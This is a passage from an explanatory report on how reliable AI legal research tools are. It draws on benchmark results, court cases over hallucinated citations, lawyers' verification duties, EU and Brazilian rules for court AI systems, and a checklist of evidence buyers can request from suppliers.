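A year after the Stanford study, a test that included human lawyers gave much more favourable results. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), American law firms wrote 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers supplied by one American firm answered the same questions, using any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing where each came from. Accuracy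 made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialist products between 78% and 81%. The specialist products scored an average of six points higher on sources. A firm that pays for one may therefore get better citations but not more accurate answers.

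The lawyers' score probably understates how good their work was. Their answers were shorter and lost marks for leaving out points in the reference answers, but fewer scored zero. One firm is also a small sample of the profession.

Some of the study's other figures are hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers led by 9 points where they won. Those margins imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was between five and nine. Vals AI must have calculated the margins on a different basis, so the 31 points should not be quoted as AI's typical advantage.

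### Citations from memory in Colombia

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions covering ten areas of Colombian law. The models had no internet access or legal database, so the test measured their recall, not how well AI research assistants work. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%.

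The researchers also checked 5,140 citations in the answers to 350 of the questions that required written answers. A citation counted as correct if the legal norm it cited, such as a numbered law or article, supported the claim.

| Citations | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
| Real norm, but the wrong one | 45.2% |
| Norm that does not exist | 1.6% |

About one in 29 bad citations pointed to something that did not exist, so a lawyer who checked only that each cited norm was real would have missed almost 97% of the bad citations.

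GPT-5.4 sorted the citations, although it was also one of the models tested. Three people with legal training then checked a sample of its verdicts norm by norm. They agreed with it 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation, and they upheld every error it flagged. The 53.2% is an average over very different models. GPT-5.4's own citations were correct 90.3% of the time, while those of the weakest model, Nemotron 49B, were correct 23.1% of the time.

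Answers that addressed the question directly were hardly more likely to be correct than those that did not (the correlation was 0.08), so a lawyer cannot judge whether an answer is correct by how directly it responds. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best model alone.

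### Models of late 2026

Newer models make subtler mistakes, which can appear even in a brief that cites only real cases. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, recently tested briefs written by AI. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

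Vals AI (2026) also ran a Harvey benchmark on 44 model entries in November. The models worked as agents, with tools for reading documents, and had to produce a piece of legal work that met a list of criteria. Five entries scored below 5%, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. These are not the strongest models, and the test covers much more than research, so the scores don't measure how often models answer research questions correctly. But they show that a new model is not necessarily good at legal work.

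### Why the tests disagree

The choice of questions explains much of the difference. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones, including questions on which courts disagreed or the law had changed. Vals AI used everyday questions and told the tools which jurisdiction's law to search, which removed a source of error in the tests by Magesh and colleagues. When Vals AI's questions involved more than one jurisdiction, average scores were 14 points lower. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw bench* describes an extreme case, a set built only from case-law problems that leading models had failed even with web search. Initial scores on such a set are bound to be low, so they are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions.

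The scoring method matters just as much. The Stanford study counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained one false statement, while Vals AI gave partial credit. If each of a tool's answers contains 20 statements, each statement has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that a whole answer is free of errors is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. The vendor could then advertise that 98% of the tool's statements are accurate, even though a third of its answers contain an error. Longer answers are more likely to fail the stricter rule. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

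Only Vals AI gave lawyers the same questions. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell whether a 17% error rate is higher than a junior lawyer's. But lawyers may also make different kinds of mistakes. In the Vals AI test, both the lawyers and ChatGPT answered a fifty-state question correctly but cited only a few public sources.

The results also depend on which companies took part. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not join the Vals AI test, and the research company vLex withdrew, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so its published scores may over-represent products that did well. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The Stanford researchers did not need the vendors' approval, but they needed access, and Thomson Reuters refused them its main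 research tool three times before the first results came out.

### What the court record shows

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of British cases, which reached 100 in October 2026, including suspected cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

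These counts cannot give an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material, so it leaves out filings that had no errors and filings whose errors nobody noticed. It also over-represents the errors that are easiest to catch. An opposing lawyer can quickly discover that a cited case was invented, but may never notice a relevant case that both sides missed.

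The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November the fourth quarter had added 117, on pace for about 200, though some recent rulings have probably not reached the database yet. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases "all things considered". This improvement plausibly explains a fall in invented cases, but if tools stop inventing cases and continue to misdescribe real ones, the count will fall faster than the number of misleading filings.

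*United States v. Farris* (2026), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, shows how a specialist tool can mislead a lawyer without inventing a case. The court had appointed a lawyer to represent a man convicted of drug offences. The lawyer had a staff member upload documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the appeal brief, and the lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

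All the authorities in the brief were real, but three quotations were not. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence. The lawyer had 40 years of practice and no disciplinary record. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials responsible for discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

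Correcting such a brief also requires checking how it describes the cases. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. That version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

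Some lawyers misunderstand what their software does. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm submitted eight filings that cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. Others use AI without intending to. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and that it apparently came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" (*AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the newspaper).

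Penalties vary widely. A Delaware magistrate judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each over invented authorities but spared their local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and found that the two courts agreed on the duty to verify but differed on how harshly to punish a breach.

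### What professional rules demand

American lawyers had a duty to check their work before AI. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that most states have adopted in some form. The rules require lawyers to be competent, to be honest with courts and to supervise the people who help them. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI. The opinion does not bind the states, but courts cite it, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Farris*.

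The committee advised that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not reread every contract in a larger set. Checking a sample of a classifier's output relies on the same reasoning. The committee set a stricter standard for documents that go to a court. Lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority.

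In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must check every citation whatever tool they use, and that citing real cases does not excuse false quotations. It also criticised the lawyer for leaving the supervision of AI-generated work to staff. Some courts now include the duty to check in their procedural rules. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, one American state changed its rules in 2026 to require people who file documents to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

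The leading English decision is *Ayinde v Haringey*, which the High Court decided together with a second case in June 2025. In the first case, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a homeless client's claim against a London council. In the second, a client suing a bank had done the legal research himself with AI, and his solicitor had used it without checking. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' case-law website or a reputable publisher's database, before relying on them. The same duty applies when a trainee, a colleague, the client or anyone else did the research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent a repeat.

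Judges have the same problem. Manrique and colleagues cite a survey of 3,152 employees of Colombia's courts, about a third of whom had used AI systems, most often ChatGPT. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after staff members had used AI. Official guidance in England makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. A false statement in a judgment does more lasting harm than one in a brief, because the judgment goes into the databases that lawyers and research assistants search.

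### Checking an answer before relying on it

Magesh and colleagues describe a dilemma in which verifying every statement takes up much of the time the tool saved, but skipping verification risks a breach of professional duties. Starting with the authorities that would change the advice if wrong makes the work more manageable, although anything filed in court still needs a full check.

1. **Check that each authority exists.** Look up the citation in an official or reputable database, and make sure that the name, court and year match. An invented case can carry a citation that belongs to a real one, as happened in the 2023 New York brief. CourtListener's free look-up tool handles one citation at a time, so a lawyer who pastes in a whole paragraph gets only the first. Its interface for developers can compare a whole brief with more than 18 million citations. If the service finds no match, the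 case may be missing from its collection, so the lawyer should try another database before concluding that it is fake.

2. **Read the passage.** Search the decision for the quoted words, then read enough around them to see whether the judge was giving the court's own view or repeating a party's argument. Check how the court finally ruled. Several of the errors in the Stanford study reversed the outcome. If the decision does not support the claim, remove the claim too.

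3. **Check that the law is still valid.** Run a citator on the decision and on any older decision whose rule it repeats. Since citators often disagree, use a second one for a precedent that the case depends on. For a statute, find the version in force on the relevant date. If the answer states a rule without a source, find one or leave the rule out.

4. **Search again by a different route.** Remove the topic filter, look for authorities that help the other side, and check the most recent decisions separately. Then start from the statute and list the decisions that cite it. In the deposit example, such a list would probably have included the new ruling, whatever its subject label.

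A second chatbot is a poor substitute for these steps. It can help find the relevant passage, but the Colombian results suggest that two models may agree because they make the same mistake. In Verma's tests, models also often accepted a citation to the wrong page of the right case.

The lawyer should keep a record of the databases, search terms and dates used in the final search. No search can prove that nothing is missing, but the record is the best evidence that the research was reasonable. The court asked whether the lawyer had done reasonable research in *Smith v. Lewis*, the 1975 case about the overlooked pension.

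## Assurance across the legal sector: rules, audits and disclosure

A lawyer can find the errors in one answer by checking it carefully, but working out how often a tool goes wrong takes many answers or the supplier's own test results. Assurance is evidence, which others can check, that a tool is reliable enough for a stated use. The EU and Brazil have written rules that require some assurance for tools that courts use, but there are almost no such requirements for tools that lawyers use.

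### When the EU treats a legal tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 but applying in stages, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. This entry also covers systems used in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

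The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets that entry. Neither the draft nor the final version will be legally binding. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

A tool is high-risk under this entry only if the supplier intends it for a court or for someone working on a court's instructions, such as a court-appointed expert. The entry does not cover tools for the parties or their lawyers, even when those tools produce documents for a judge. It therefore excludes a research assistant sold only to law firms, but may cover the same product if it is sold to judges.

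The Act also requires the tool to help with legal research and interpretation "and" with applying the law, but the Commission treats either activity as enough. If the Court of Justice read "and" literally, far fewer tools would qualify.

In the Commission's view, a tool interprets when it gives meaning to the statutes or decisions it finds, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion. Retrieval alone does not normally count as interpretation. A program that analyses the facts of a case, picks precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk, while one that searches by keyword or by area of law, such as family maintenance, is a search engine.

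The Act also leaves out purely ancillary administrative tasks that do not affect justice in individual cases. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of its advice service on the Act, gives as examples anonymising judgments and assigning cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holidays. A program that assigns cases could fall outside this exception if it also assessed whether the court had jurisdiction or whether a case needed a panel of judges.

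In principle, the Act's high-risk entry covers software that sorts new claims by subject, but the supplier can claim an exemption. The Act exempts, among others, systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a person's assessment, unless they profile people. A program that labels a claim "contract" or "inheritance" qualifies. It would lose the exemption if it also recommended whether the court should admit the case, unless that recommendation was limited to technical checks.

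The French routing tool, which proposes a chamber for each appeal, would probably be exempt. A European version of Brazil's VICTOR probably would not be, because matching an appeal to an existing theme can decide whether the court hears it. The Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose, so having a person check the output would not lower the risk class. A supplier also cannot avoid the classification by splitting a product into modules, because the Commission assesses the combination.

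The draft is less clear about case-law databases. Its general explanation puts search tools outside the entry, but one of its examples treats a public database with natural-language search and summaries as inside the entry but exempt. The difference matters because a supplier that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before release, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database, while a supplier whose system is outside the entry has none of these duties.

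The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. The instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy and how the supplier measured it, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. Suppliers of court tools assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to confirm it. A court that buys such a system will therefore get an accuracy figure, but may be the first outsider to test it.

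These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

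### Brazil's register of court systems

Brazil's rules already apply. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, adopted them in March 2025 as *Resolution No. 615/2025*. The resolution took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts twelve months from publication to adapt existing projects.

The resolution bans some uses outright, such as predicting from people's traits whether they will reoffend in order to justify a ruling. It lists five high-risk purposes and eight low-risk ones. They only partly match the European classes:

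| What the court's tool does | EU, under the draft guidelines | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymises judgments | Outside the entry | Low risk |
| Sorts new cases by subject | Exempt | Low risk, with a human supervisor |
| Picks precedents from the facts of a case | High-risk | Low risk, if it only supports a person's evaluation |
| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment | High-risk | Low risk, if the judge supervises and finalises it |
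| Concludes how the law applies to the facts | High-risk | High risk |

Human supervision lowers the risk class in Brazil but not in the EU. Brazil's approach spares courts paperwork, but it relies on the supervisor noticing mistakes, and a supervisor cannot easily notice a precedent the program failed to suggest. The last two rows also overlap, because a draft ruling normally contains a conclusion about how the law applies. One court could therefore register a drafting tool as low risk while another registers the same tool as high risk. A national committee with judges, court staff, lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders can reclassify the tool.

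Every AI system in these courts must be on Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for storing, testing and auditing models. A court must register a low-risk system before putting it into use and a high-risk one before development begins. For high-risk systems, it must also publish a summary of an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. The CNJ must keep a public, plain-language list of the systems and their risk levels. Case-management software must display the models it uses, their versions and their registration codes.

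High-risk systems need regular audits and continuous monitoring, while low-risk ones need periodic review. The committee sets the audit method. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can see the audit and monitoring reports, but their representatives on the committee have no vote. Each court must also report the results it intended, the results it achieved, and the system's performance and risk of error. The resolution sets no minimum accuracy, and it requires audits before deployment only "whenever possible".

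Courts must report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them. Adverse events are incidents that harm a system's operation, data security or the service to the public. Outages and leaks are easy to identify, but a classifier that mislabels one decision in ten may never be reported unless someone samples its output.

The resolution is weaker on disclosure to the parties. If generative AI helped to draft a ruling, the court's system must log its use, but the judge decides whether to mention it in the ruling. The resolution also bars courts and judges from using private commercial LLMs for high-risk purposes, such as weighing evidence.

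VICTOR, the country's best-known legal classifier, is exempt from these requirements. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, explains that the CNJ has no authority to regulate the Supreme Federal Court. The court can adopt the same practices voluntarily, but it is not obliged to register VICTOR or report how often officials reject its suggestions.

### French criteria and Council of Europe guidance

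In 2025 a working group at France's Cour de cassation proposed a way to decide whether a court should build a tool in the first place. The group, which included judges, registry staff and the court's own data scientists, asked all the court's judges what they needed and assessed each proposed use on five sets of criteria:

- Ethical: is the use compatible with fundamental rights, and is the computing power in proportion to the problem?
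- Legal: does it comply with the AI Act and data-protection law?
- Functional: will it improve the quality of the work or save time, and by how much?
- Technical: do usable data exist, and can current methods do the job?
- Economic: what will staff, training and operation cost?

Ethical criteria take priority over the rest. The group assessed each use in writing and with scores, and recommended repeating the evaluation throughout a tool's life, up to a decision to abandon it. A monitoring committee of judges, scientists and other staff would carry out these evaluations.

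Under the criteria, a court must ask what a tool is for before it asks how accurate the tool is. However, the criteria set no minimum accuracy, and the court would largely be judging tools that its own staff had built. The working group partly recognised this problem, since it also called for active supervision by the national AI Act authority and stressed that any ethics committee for the courts must be independent. It expected most uses in the justice system to fall outside the high-risk class because the exceptions are broad. For those uses, a court's own criteria may be the main check.

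The group based its principles on a 2018 ethical charter from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe body that works on the efficiency of justice. The charter has five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and human control of decisions. CEPEJ's *Réflexions de l'AIAB sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans les systèmes judiciaires* (2025), written by its advisory board on AI, is more specific. It recommends regular audits of both data and models, and open publication of evaluations before a court starts using a tool. The AI Act's requirement to give an accuracy figure in the instructions is much less demanding.

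The board is wary of commercial products, especially from suppliers outside the EU that keep data abroad or protect their methods as trade secrets. It prefers courts to write a strict specification and supervise each stage of the work, but would accept ready-made subscriptions for low-risk uses. CEPEJ also offers courts a self-assessment tool based on the charter. All of this is advice, and a court can complete the self-assessment without showing it to anyone.

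### England and the United States

England and the United States mostly make users responsible for checking a tool's output. Judges in England are personally responsible for what they issue, and lawyers in both countries must verify what they file. Neither country appears to have a public body that tests or approves legal research tools before they go on sale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a general, voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

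The main exception is American discovery, where a judge can order disclosure of recall, as in the Uber litigation. Subscribers to a legal database have no judge who can order this for them. Sanctions for bad filings give lawyers a reason to check, but they fall on the lawyer rather than the supplier, and the supplier's other customers do not learn from them which feature failed.

### The gaps

Most of the law that reaches a judge comes from the parties' lawyers, whose tools the court rules do not cover. Brazil's resolution governs the judiciary, and the European high-risk entry excludes parties' representatives. A missing tenancy label in a publisher's database could therefore mislead both sides and, through their briefs, the judge, without breaking any rule on AI. One duty in the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, does apply to law firms. It requires organisations that use AI to take measures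 to support their staff's understanding of AI, but even a trained lawyer cannot see what a database left out.

Suppliers could publish their own error rates, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears to do so regularly for its citator or survey tool. LexisNexis's symbol counts and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel benchmark, both from 2026, measure other things.

Outsiders cannot easily produce the missing figures, because vendors can refuse access or withdraw from a test, as happened in the Stanford and Vals AI studies. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish test results, so a law firm that accepts such a term cannot use its own tests to warn others. Such bans are usually traced to the database company Oracle, after the computer scientist David DeWitt published an unflattering benchmark in the 1980s.

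Legal research is concentrated in a few companies, so a hidden error in one company's index can reach thousands of firms at once. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, Practical Law and CoCounsel, and its main American rival is LexisNexis. Products from different companies may also run on the same language model, which makes checking one against another less useful. CEPEJ's advisers add that models trained largely on English-language case law could spread common-law habits into civil-law countries. Brazil tells its courts to avoid depending on a single supplier, which is easier for courts that build their own tools.

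The sector also has no shared way to report errors. A private correction, such as Bloomberg's changes to BCite after the New Jersey test, helps the next person who looks up that case, but nobody can combine it with other corrections to find patterns. Charlotin's database covers only false material that came to a court's attention. Brazil's 72-hour rule is the closest thing to a common system, but it covers only courts.

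### Compulsory tests, certificates and public benchmarks

The best argument for compulsory testing is that users cannot see what a tool misses, so they cannot reward the supplier whose tool misses less. People whose cases a court misroutes did not choose the tool. Shared testing would also take less work. If 500 firms each labelled 400 items to test the same product, they would label 200,000 items in total, and each firm would get a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A single shared sample of 2,000 items would take 1% of the work and give every firm a margin of about 2 points, although a firm with unusual documents would still need its own test.

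Opponents can point out that no single pass mark suits both a browsing list and a citator. Testing costs also fall hardest on small and free services. A non-profit publisher might drop its subject filter rather than pay for a compulsory test, leaving users with a longer list. A rule limited to AI would also miss older tools, since the citators that Hellyer found unreliable depended heavily on human editors. Delay also harms users when a new tool is better than the alternative, as Vals AI's comparison with lawyers suggests some are.

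The objection about pass marks is a good argument against a fixed threshold, but not against a duty to test tools and publish the results. That duty is easiest to justify for tools that courts apply to individual cases, because the people affected have no choice. The cost objection is stronger for free research sites. Making the duty stricter for riskier uses, as Brazil does, would answer much of that objection, provided that providers of low-risk tools still had to publish a basic error rate.

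Certification would help buyers, such as small firms, that lack the staff to judge a test report. But suppliers can quickly replace the model in a legal tool without visibly changing the tool, so a certificate would have to name the version, document collection and use it covers, and expire when any of them changed. Certification could also make users careless, and lawyers would still have a duty to check every citation.

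Existing certificates mostly apply to the company rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that Brazil's resolution recommends as a reference, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a supplier could meet them and still sell a poor classifier.

Public benchmarks test every product on the same questions and let outsiders correct the answers. The corrections to LaborBench's reference answers show why this is useful. The US government has run a public evaluation before, in the TREC Legal Track. But a developer can tune a product to published questions until its score no longer predicts its performance elsewhere. Results on American unemployment insurance are weak evidence of how a product will perform on French contract law. Benchmarks also need legal experts, who are expensive.

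A benchmark's organiser could protect the test by keeping the current questions and answers secret, then publish each set once a new one replaces it so that others can find mistakes in the answers. The results would be most useful if suppliers could not withdraw after seeing their scores. Such a benchmark would help buyers narrow the choice, but they would still have to try the remaining products on their own documents.

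### What to ask a supplier

No current rule gives buyers all the evidence they need, so they have to ask for it, preferably before signing a contract. A court can require this evidence in its tender, and a small firm can ask for it through a bar association or a group of libraries.

1. **A statement of use and coverage.** It should name the intended users, tasks, courts, languages and dates, and the kinds of document that the product leaves out. This proves what the supplier is prepared to stand behind, and it shows which documents the accuracy figures cannot describe.

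2. **Category definitions and labelling guidelines, with agreement between annotators.** Kappa for each category proves whether trained people could apply it consistently. High agreement does not prove that the categories suit the buyer's work.

3. **Full test counts for each category.** The supplier should give correct flags, false flags and misses, along with the product version, the test date and the prevalence of the category. These prove how the product did on one collection and let the buyer recalculate every percentage.

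4. **An elusion test.** A random sample of rejected items, with its size and the number of misses, proves a lower limit on recall. Without it, a claim that a search is complete has no support.

5. **For a citator, results on known overrulings and on ordinary citations.** The overrulings show how often the tool would miss a dangerous precedent, and the ordinary citations show how many needless warnings a lawyer would have to read.

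6. **A trial on the buyer's own documents.** This is the best evidence of how the product will perform for that buyer, and the supplier cannot have tuned the product to a sample it has never seen.

7. **An independent test report, complete and with its funding.** It proves that someone outside the company could obtain the result. A summary chosen by the supplier proves much less, because it may omit the weak categories.

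8. **A change log, with a retest after each change of model.** This proves that the figures still belong to the product on sale. If the supplier cannot say which model version is running, its earlier test results may describe a different product.

9. **An error log.** It should list reported mistakes, the time taken to correct them and how the supplier told affected users. A good log proves that the supplier investigates complaints. A nearly empty one may mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is reporting.

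10. **A record behind each label.** The date, the version and whether a person or a program assigned the label prove where a mistake came from.

11. **Certificates and registrations.** An ISO certificate proves that an auditor examined the company's management. An EU registration as an exempt system proves that the supplier has declared the tool not to be high-risk. Neither proves that the labels are right.

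12. **The contract itself.** It should let the buyer test the product, publish the results and leave if accuracy falls below an agreed level. These terms prove nothing about accuracy, but a supplier's refusal to let customers publish results is a good reason to give its own figures less weight.
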